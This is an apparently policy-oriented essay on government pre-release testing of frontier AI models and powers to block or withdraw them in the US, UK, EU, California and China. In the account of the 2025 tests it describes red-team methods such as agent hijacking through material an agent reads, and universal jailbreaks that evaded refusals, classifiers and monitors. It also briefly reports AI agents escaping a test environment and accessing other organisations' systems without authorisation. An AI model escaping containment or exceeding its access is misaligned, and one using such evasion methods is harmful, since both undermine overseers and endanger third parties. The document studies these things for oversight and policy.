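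This reply is good but incomplete. A new statute would not remove the old power unless Congress specified that it did, and an administration that disliked the new procedure could keep using export controls. American regulators are also losing some of their independence from the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral oversight by independent agencies. Judges might therefore become the main safeguard against favouritism, and a company could lose months of sales before it won its case.

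People who have watched other regulators worry that a power to block would delay releases. Developers release new models every few months, and Sexton concedes that an agency like the Food and Drug Administration can take years. He cites a sunscreen ingredient that the agency approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia. A law could limit the delay by letting a model go on sale after, say, 30 days unless the government objects.

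A deadline only works if the testers can meet it. Khan observes that OpenAI's compulsory test would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to run it. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a proper test takes six weeks. CAISI would always have two or three full tests running. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, somewhat above the Associated Press's figure, and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million. That seems small compared with what the developers spend.

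Industry could also capture the process. Under the FRONTIER Act, labs would pay their own auditors, and Sexton warns that these auditors could become rubber stamps. A government agency that depends on developers for its methods has a related problem. Khan warns that when an agency can revise its own standards, the company with the most expertise always has a chance to sway it.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from industry and assign auditors, so that no company could choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random in high-stakes cases. These measures would reduce auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit, but most of the people who best understand frontier models would still be people who have worked, or hope to work, for the companies that build them.

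The last objection is that developers would show testers less if the testers could block releases. Supporters can answer with compulsory access, penalties for misleading statements and protection for employees who report problems. These measures would give testers most of the documents and the models. They would do less to keep engineers sharing informal guesses, so testers would probably hear fewer of them. That loss matters more if the guesses lead to anything beyond patches.

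### Four questions that divide the two sides

Both sides accept that dangerous models need testing. They disagree about four factual questions, and anyone who changed their mind about these would have good reason to change sides.

The case for a power to block depends partly on whether developers act on serious findings voluntarily, even when that means delaying a launch or giving up a profitable product. A good record at the leading firms would not settle this, because a law has to cover the least careful developer as well as the average one.

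People also disagree about whether governments already have enough power. A state can pressure a developer through export controls, government purchasing, or general product safety laws. A new power would add little if officials can use these tools quickly and fairly when a tester finds something dangerous. The case for a statute is much stronger if these tools are too broad to address a specific flaw or do not cover domestic users.

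Voluntary access may also not last. Developers currently get free expert help and some goodwill in return for sharing their models. They might value the arrangement less after a finding that cost them a billion dollars, or under a government they distrusted. If they stopped sharing models, the agreements would lose their main advantage over a law, which is deeper access.

Finally, the tests may not be reliable enough to justify a block. Suppose 5 models in every 100 are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 4 of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 95. A government that blocked every flagged model would stop 13 or 14, most of them safe. That might still be worth it if the 4 dangerous models could have helped someone start an epidemic and a second test could clear the safe ones within weeks, but it would be hard to defend if the blocks lasted a year and the dangerous models were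 only slightly more dangerous than those already on sale.

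## What developers fixed after the 2025 tests

The best-documented evidence on whether developers act on findings voluntarily comes from 2025, when CAISI and AISI attacked the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic. On 12 September, both companies described the testers' findings and their own responses. They had fixed many problems, sometimes within days, although no law required it. But most of the fixes seem to have taken fairly little effort, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had finished patching a jailbreak that AISI had found.

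### CAISI and ChatGPT Agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a user's behalf. Users can log it in to an email account and let it read their files, so an attacker who took control of it could do serious damage.

Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the product worked, and the team then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI, the team found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session. The attacker could also have posed as the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

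At first, OpenAI's other protections seemed to make the flaws impossible to exploit. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack that misleads an AI agent through the material it reads while working. The combined attack worked about half the time, which would be enough for a criminal who could try it on thousands of people.

OpenAI wrote in its post that CAISI's team had at first thought the flaws useless. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* summarised that post but attributed the misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers.

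OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Its customers had been exposed since the launch. OpenAI dated the work to July, so the exposure probably lasted a couple of weeks at most. The company did not say whether anyone else had found the flaws in that time.

The power to block releases would not have helped here, because nobody knew about the flaws on launch day. CAISI's early access to the product probably did help, even though it produced no results until after the release. But OpenAI also had its own interest in fixing the flaws quickly, since customers would soon leave if strangers could get into their accounts.

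### AISI and the defences against biological misuse

AISI's work with OpenAI was larger and dealt with biological weapons. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the product as if it had that capability and put several layers of protection around the model.

OpenAI first trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier then picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a monitor, a slower model that reasoned about whether each answer was safe to show. OpenAI also looked for suspicious accounts and banned them. A universal jailbreak was useful only if it got past the refusals, the classifier and the monitor before OpenAI banned the account.

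AISI started attacking these defences in May 2025, with access to helpful-only models as well as the safeguard prototypes. Its testers could also read the monitor's reasoning, which probably showed them why an attempt had failed.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a launch-day document on the product's risks, describes four rounds in which AISI attacked the safeguards and OpenAI patched them. AISI began with o3, an older OpenAI model, and an earlier version of the safeguards. It found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI had patched all seven by the launch.

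This is good evidence for testing by agreement. The attacks were serious, OpenAI fixed them before the public could use the product, and it published the number found and the number fixed.

However, OpenAI still planned to send the updated system back for further testing, so AISI had apparently not checked the finished defences when the product went on sale. A patch can also stop the exact attack that a tester submitted but miss a close variant. The earlier rounds of testing would have exposed some bad patches, but not those made after the last round.

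OpenAI also supplied the dangerous questions that the testers used. An attacker with a different plan would ask different questions, and some of those might be easier to get answered. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites research on the company's classifiers in which jailbreaking was harder for some questions than for others.

### GPT-5 and the unfinished patch

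OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, three weeks after ChatGPT Agent. Both institutes had early access and tested the model's safeguards and its abilities in biology, chemistry and cyber-attacks. CAISI did so under a newly updated agreement.

AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making it less capable. The monitor still caught the dangerous answers from all but one jailbreak, which "evades all layers of mitigations and is being patched", according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI published the card on the day it released GPT-5.

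This was either a new attack or a way round one of July's patches. Either way, OpenAI knew about a hole in its defences against biological misuse and launched the model before closing it. The company argued that anyone trying to create this jailbreak would have triggered numerous warnings, leading to a ban.

OpenAI had some encouraging evidence that its bans worked. While testing ChatGPT Agent, it sent two days of its red-teamers' conversations through its normal enforcement process. Every red-teamer who was active on those days was queued for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. Those red-teamers may not have tried very hard to hide, however.

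Attackers without AISI's access also did much worse against GPT-5. OpenAI hired 19 people with biology doctorates, who spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for jailbreaks. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Only three produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked all three.

In a public contest, participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 good jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking the system and found one possible way past every layer, but that method made the answers much worse.

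So AISI's jailbreak was probably hard to copy. OpenAI also expected a biological attack to require weeks or months of help from the model. If the patch took four days, someone who found the same jailbreak on launch day would have lost the use of it long before finishing the attack.

However, bans might not stop somebody who bought a finished jailbreak or got it from a friend. The warnings would have come from the failed attempts that an attacker makes while developing a jailbreak, and this person could skip those. Since this jailbreak evaded the monitor, using it might have triggered few warnings or none. OpenAI also watches social media and pays researchers for reports of universal jailbreaks, which should help more with attacks that people share openly than with those they keep to themselves.

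AISI's testing could not settle this because OpenAI had switched off the bans so that the testers could work faster, which was sensible for finding flaws. The testers beat the model, the classifier and the monitor, and OpenAI then relied on the bans, the only layer they had not tested.

OpenAI also gave no date for the patch. In its September post, five weeks after the launch, it reported that it had strengthened its monitoring against a set of universal jailbreaks from AISI. It did not mention this jailbreak specifically, but the set may well have included it.

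OpenAI released GPT-5 without waiting for the patch, which was probably defensible. The extra risk over a few days looks small, and a company that wanted to hide the problem would not have described it on launch day. Still, this case is better evidence than any quick fix of whether developers act without being forced, because OpenAI had something to lose by waiting. A regulator with the power to block releases could have asked OpenAI to finish the patch first, but AISI could only report the jailbreak and leave OpenAI to judge whether its bans were good enough.

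OpenAI treated some of FAR.AI's findings similarly. It was working on some of the weaknesses and planned to strengthen the system after the release. It seems to have regarded a launch as one step in ongoing repairs. This approach is reasonable for small flaws but riskier for large ones, and OpenAI itself decided which flaws were small and which were large.

### More than a dozen reports

By the time of the September post, AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI's engineers changed the product, corrected how the company enforced its policies, and trained some of its classifiers further.

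The changes to the product addressed configuration flaws that AISI had found, through which dangerous material could enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Even a perfect classifier can't catch text that never reaches it, so a tester who examined only the classifier would have missed these flaws. OpenAI considered the tests of the whole product especially valuable.

OpenAI said that it "triaged" the reports, meaning it assessed them and decided what to do, and described what "some" of them had led to. It did not say that it had fixed every one. Some of the reports may cover the seven attacks from July, and a single report may cover several flaws, so readers can't tell from the post how many were still open in September.

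According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought that the defences had become much stronger. Towards the end of the work, developing a universal attack on the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This is real progress, but AISI was still finding such attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, describes significant progress in some companies' defences against biological misuse, as well as universal jailbreaks in every system AISI tested.

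Numbers on how much the fixes helped are hard to find. In July, OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately difficult examples. The monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, and about a third of the conversations it flagged were harmless. The GPT-5 card gives the same scores because OpenAI used the same models for these protections and did not test them again.

The false alarms also show that a fix may hinder legitimate users as well as take up engineers' time. OpenAI could make the monitor stricter to catch more weapons-makers, but it would then block more biologists working on vaccines. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it chose to catch more dangerous conversations and accept that some harmless ones would be blocked. OpenAI made this sacrifice voluntarily, but it was modest because most customers never ask about biology.

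### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with new safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like OpenAI, it acted as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers.

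Both institutes tested several versions of these classifiers, including prototypes that Anthropic had not yet deployed. Anthropic also gave the institutes its detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers, so the testers could start with the most important questions.

Anthropic described five kinds of weakness that they found:

| Weakness | Anthropic's response by September 2025 |
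|---|---|
| Prompt injection, or hidden instructions that mislead a model | Patched |
| A universal jailbreak that evaded the standard detection methods | Restructured the safeguards |
| Requests disguised with ciphers and similar methods | Improved detection |
| Universal jailbreaks that obscured inputs and outputs | Made targeted improvements to the filters |
| A universal jailbreak refined by an automated system | Still using it to improve the safeguards |

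The redesign is the best evidence in the 2025 record that a developer will do more than the minimum, because Anthropic meant it to address a whole class of attack. Redesigns also take longer than patches. In its May report on its safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it could often adjust a classifier in one to ten days but expected changes to the architecture to take weeks or months.

Anthropic reported only that the testers found vulnerabilities "both before and after deployment", so it is unclear when they found this jailbreak. If the classifiers were still a prototype, no customer was relying on them yet, and Anthropic had strong reason to get the design right before using it. But if the testers found the jailbreak after May, Claude Opus 4 may have stayed on sale for weeks with a known weakness, perhaps under a temporary patch.

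The last weakness in the table was apparently still open, since Anthropic did not say that it had fixed it. The testers had built a system that started with a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic had learned of this only recently, so an unfinished fix is not very surprising. Patching one jailbreak would also do little to stop a system that can produce others.

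When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it expected people to discover new jailbreaks and that it would have to improve its defences quickly. The May report stated that outside researchers and other red-teamers had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and that effective remedies were "available for all of these".

A developer may have a remedy available and not apply it. Anthropic said that its choice of response and its timing would depend on how widely known a jailbreak was, how well it worked, how much work the remedy would take to implement, and how much the remedy would inconvenience legitimate users. These are sensible considerations, and a regulator would probably weigh them too. But Anthropic loses customers if it blocks too many harmless questions, while most of the harm from letting dangerous ones through falls on the public.

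### What the system cards add

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4.1 in August, says the company ran no new evaluations with its government partners before releasing the model because it was only slightly better than Claude Opus 4. Readers could easily take Anthropic's September post to mean that both governments had examined each model before its release, since it said the institutes had evaluated the company's classifiers on "models like Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 prior to deployment".

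The two statements can both be true. The institutes may have kept testing the classifiers with an early copy of the new model, while nobody repeated the government tests of what the model itself could do. That would have been a reasonable use of the testers' time, given how little had changed. But Anthropic did not explain this in September, and anyone who read only the post would probably overestimate how much testing Claude Opus 4.1 had received.

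The institutes jointly tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, looking at its abilities related to weapons, cyber-attacks and acting on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which is more than 120 pages long, describes the tests in two short paragraphs near the end. It gives no results, so a customer who read it in May could not have learned from it whether the two governments had found anything wrong.

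OpenAI was more open about this. On the day each product launched, it disclosed the number of universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent and the unfinished patch for GPT-5. Its September post contained less information about the patch, although it came later and dealt specifically with the government tests. The long technical document is often a better source than the announcement for how a developer handled a finding.

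### How many findings stayed open

The institutes did little to fill these gaps. The AI Security Institute published a short statement in September that directed readers to the two posts and added no findings. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same two weeks later, crediting CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements". Neither institute disputed the companies' accounts, which is mildly reassuring because both institutes knew what they had reported to the companies.

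In December, AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biological red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities" (Beaumont, 2025). That is more than the "more than a dozen" OpenAI reported, presumably because it includes vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's systems and perhaps some from the autumn. He put this under a heading about helping to fix critical vulnerabilities but did not say how many were fixed. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a member of AISI's red team mentioned "working together to fix a number of attacks" with the two companies (Davies, 2025).

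If AISI had found 40 vulnerabilities, these statements would all be true whether the companies had fixed 38 of them or 20. Fixing 38 would be strong evidence for relying on developers' goodwill, while fixing only 20 would be rather worrying, depending on what the other 20 were.

A company that describes an unfixed flaw tells attackers where to look, which is why OpenAI withheld details of some attacks. But a developer could publish how many serious findings it received, how many it had fixed after 30 and 90 days, and how many the testers had checked again, because these counts would help an attacker very little. It could also describe each flaw after fixing it, as software companies routinely do.

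The missing count may sound worse than it is, because the testers had so much help. OpenAI pointed out that some of AISI's findings would have been much harder for an outsider to reach. A developer might reasonably fix such a flaw later and deal first with one that takes little skill to exploit. But real attackers have no time limit and can share what they learn. Davies expected their methods to become more complex as the defences improved.

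Few outsiders can check what the companies and AISI reported. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University who studies AI and cybersecurity, told CyberScoop that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release. This fits those reports, but it is one researcher's impression, and he could not have known which findings the developers had yet to address.

The record is also limited to two companies, both of which chose to write about their work. Davies said that his team had worked with most of the leading developers, but he named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The others may have fixed just as much without announcing it, or they may have fixed less. Davies attributed the improvement in safeguards mainly to companies' investment, not to models becoming more intelligent, so a developer that doesn't spend the money can't expect its next model's safeguards to improve on their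 own.

Even these two companies concentrated on a narrow set of dangers, sensibly starting with the weapons that could kill the most people. AISI's work with OpenAI dealt with biological misuse as OpenAI's own policies defined it. Anthropic did not design its new safeguards to stop jailbreaks that work on only one question, or misuse unrelated to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Davies reported that his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but only about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other kinds of harm.

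## Which governments can stop a release by law

Governments differ greatly in whether they already have enough power to act on a testing institute's findings. Suppose testers found another jailbreak like the one that got past GPT-5's refusals, classifier and monitor, and the developer again launched before patching it. In December 2026, the European Commission could ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model in Europe, and fine it for refusing. China's internet regulator could block a product before its public release. No authority in Britain or California has a power written for this purpose, and the US federal government would have to rely on export-control law.

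### The American order, step by step

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out something like a licensing process with the decision left out.

The text in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the process. They had to develop the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. A developer could then ask whether a model still under development had crossed that threshold. If the NSA's director decided it had, the developer could give the government its 30 days of early access before trusted partners got the model. The government and the developer would choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

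The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. Just Security notes that it also does not state the purpose of the 30 days, although press coverage suggests that officials would use them to find and address vulnerabilities. The order would not let the NSA postpone a release, even if the agency discovered on day 29 that the model could shut down a power grid.

The order's statement about mandatory licensing, in section 3(c), limits only how officials may read that section. It does not promise that the government will never block a model, and section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give to government departments. The order did not stop the Commerce Department from using export-control law against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed it. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if a 30-day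 review took 60 days.

CAISI has only a small role in this process. The lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design it, but the order does not name CAISI. It also does not list the Commerce Department among those the NSA director should consult before designating a model. If CAISI found that a model was unusually good at breaking into networks, its staff could presumably contact the NSA, but the process includes no formal way to submit the finding. The process is even less suited to a finding about biological weapons, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities.

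The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the secret criteria, and that the public will not get the usual chance to comment on them. Foreign developers may have another reason to stay away, because they would be submitting their models to an American spy agency. The Congressional Research Service saw possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It added that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

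### The framework nobody has published

A White House official said the agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

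Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review under agreed security terms. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. It therefore doesn't cover the best Chinese open models, whose developers would have been unlikely to submit them anyway. Officials have considered other tools for those models, including the Entity List, a trade blacklist that could cut off American access to them.

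One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters a lot to AISI because most of the leading models it wants to test are American. The secrecy may also favour some companies over others. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the text.

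The Center for American Progress, the think tank where Conner works, goes further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, arguing that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks after that episode, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

This account of the pressure seems right, but "licensing" may suggest protections that companies don't have. A company that applies for a licence can usually read the conditions and appeal a refusal, but it may be able to do neither when it gets a request from a government that has just taken a rival's product offline. The arrangement is also an unreliable way to act on findings, since no rule obliges officials to make such a request when a tester finds something dangerous.

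The think tank wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. It describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address these issues. Neither bill is law. The White House accord of 29 September is also voluntary, so it does not create such a power. It includes independent audits, and Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

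### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It applies to any developer that places such a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most advanced models must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one. They must also assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", which include large-scale cyber-attacks and help with weapons.

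The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing force. The office can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and the developer must give access, including to source code if asked. Finally, it can request measures, from fixing a weakness to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

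If a developer refuses a request under the last of these powers, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The text of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, seems to allow quick action in an emergency. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model has no such condition, although any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission will probably move slowly. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also from the Commission, calls technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for when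 these are not enough. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of ordering measures.

The Act is much better suited to reversing a release than to preventing one. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and it is unclear whether the Commission could hold back a model that had never been on the market.

Parliament and the member states amended the Act in July 2026 but left these powers in place. The law firm WSGR still listed restriction, withdrawal and recall among them in August. The amendment mainly postponed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and medical devices. It also extended the AI Office's supervision to certain products made by the developers of the underlying models, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That could help with findings about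 safeguards, because a classifier or an account ban is often part of the product rather than the underlying model.

### What Brussels has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

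In September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly over specific incidents.

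The Commission revealed in October that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had first reviewed documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. This gives the AI Office an advantage over AISI and CAISI, which can only ask again if a developer sends them too little.

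But lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It applies to developers that place models on the market, so it may not cover an agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If so, EU law has much the same gap on internal use that the Commons business committee found in British law.

The AI Office had apparently not fined a developer or taken a model off the market by early December, but four months is too short to conclude that it never will. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, whose rules for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. A developer might replace its best model several times in a year, so an investigation at that pace could end with an order to withdraw a model that few people still used.

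The office is also understaffed. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while AISI, which has no power to issue orders, has more than 100 technical staff. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Until then, the office will probably find it easier to get information and promises from developers than to prove that a model is too dangerous to sell.

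### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body.

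The government has not introduced this bill, and the business secretary's remarks to the BBC in December 2026 suggest it won't soon. AISI therefore remains an ordinary part of a government department, and ministers could shrink it or change its remit without a vote in Parliament.

Other British laws do not fill the gap very well. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom ask a court to block an online service, but the Act's duties mainly concern illegal content and the protection of children. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block the sale of a company or its assets on security grounds, but not the launch of a product. If AISI told a minister that a new model could plan a serious cyber-attack, the minister could phone the developer's chief executive, warn the public or ask Parliament for an emergency law. The phone call might well work, but compliance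 would still be voluntary.

### California's disclosure law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

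Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

No official has to approve a release under the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen others (2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to verify their claims. The report describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. According to the report, the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

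The law could still delay a launch, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty. If the framework promises not to release a model until the developer has fixed a certain kind of weakness, releasing it earlier would break the law. Making voluntary promises binding in this way is useful for regulating companies that know more than the regulator does.

However, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The companies that promise the most in their frameworks take on the greatest legal risk, which may encourage them to promise less. States also can't rely on federal support, since Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.

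### China's filing before launch

China comes closest to requiring a licence. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. The company applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and officials can test the product themselves. The company cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. The regulator had accepted filings for 346 services by the end of March 2025.

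A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out the tests. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and must show that the model refuses at least 95% of them. To discourage models that refuse everything, the standard also requires the model to refuse no more than 5% of a set of questions that it should answer.

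These tests suit a government that wants to control what a chatbot tells millions of ordinary users, but they are less suited to the dangers that AISI and CAISI look for. A model that gave 50 bad answers in 1,000 would pass comfortably, but a single universal jailbreak might be enough for somebody who wanted to make a weapon. The first group of risks includes terrorism and threats to national security, but a model can withstand a list of questions much more easily than weeks of attack by experts.

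China requires a check before launch, yet its open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. This answers the objection that blocking powers stop a country's companies from building leading models, but it is weaker evidence that the check makes those models safe. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover a company that publishes a model's weights for foreigners to download.

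If a company breaks the rules after launch, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. Few people who want Britain or America to have the power to block releases would copy this system, because a regulator that judges political content could use that power to silence critics. But a law could let officials block a model because it helps attackers, while forbidding them to consider its political content. Anthropic's proposal tries to do this by limiting the power to four dangers.

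### Where a tester's finding can go

An institute's finding can lead to a block only if it reaches somebody who has the power to act on it.

| Body | Demand access? | Publish findings? | Stop a release? | Reverse a release? | Formal route for an institute's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No | Yes, within its agreements | No | No | None to the NSA director |
| US agencies acting under Executive Order 14409 | No | Benchmark classified; may share results with developers | No | No | None specified |
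| AISI | No | Yes, within its agreements | No | No | To ministers, who have no specific power to block |
| EU AI Office | Yes | In part, subject to confidentiality | Unclear before launch | Yes | Alerts from the EU's own scientific panel only |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | No | Anonymised yearly summary of incidents from 2027 | No | No | None |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Lists accepted services, not test results | Yes | Yes | Required test results go straight to the regulator |

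The EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and the office can then evaluate the model. AISI has no right to send such an alert. If its testers found a universal jailbreak in a model on sale in the EU, they could tell the Commission informally, but their agreement with the developer might forbid it. Even if it didn't, a developer facing a European fine because of information from AISI might not send AISI its next model.

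Britain, the United States and the EU belong to an international network that is developing common methods for evaluating models. This should make it easier for one government to understand another's results, but it does not oblige anyone to share them.

The most practical option may be for the AI Office to get this information from developers. It can demand documents from a company, and it has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about external evaluation. It could ask every developer of an advanced model to disclose any serious weakness that a government institute had reported in the past year, and to prove that it had fixed the weakness. A developer that gave a misleading answer would risk a fine, and AISI would not have to share confidential information.

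## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's export-control order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after their release. Amazon had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI could not have issued the order itself, but it tested Anthropic's repaired safeguards before Fable 5 returned to the market.

### A launch without a recorded decision

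Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block most requests for help with hacking. It gave Mythos 5 only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws in software. Someone who removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5.

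Anthropic therefore moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on those safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, AISI, private organisations and the company's own teams then attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Outside researchers in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws, also found none in more than 1,000 hours, the company said in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*.

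The 12 June statement does not give the number of narrower weaknesses the government testers found. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* includes a criticism that AISI made some progress towards a jailbreak in its first testing period. That is thin evidence, but it would be consistent with Anthropic's warning at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

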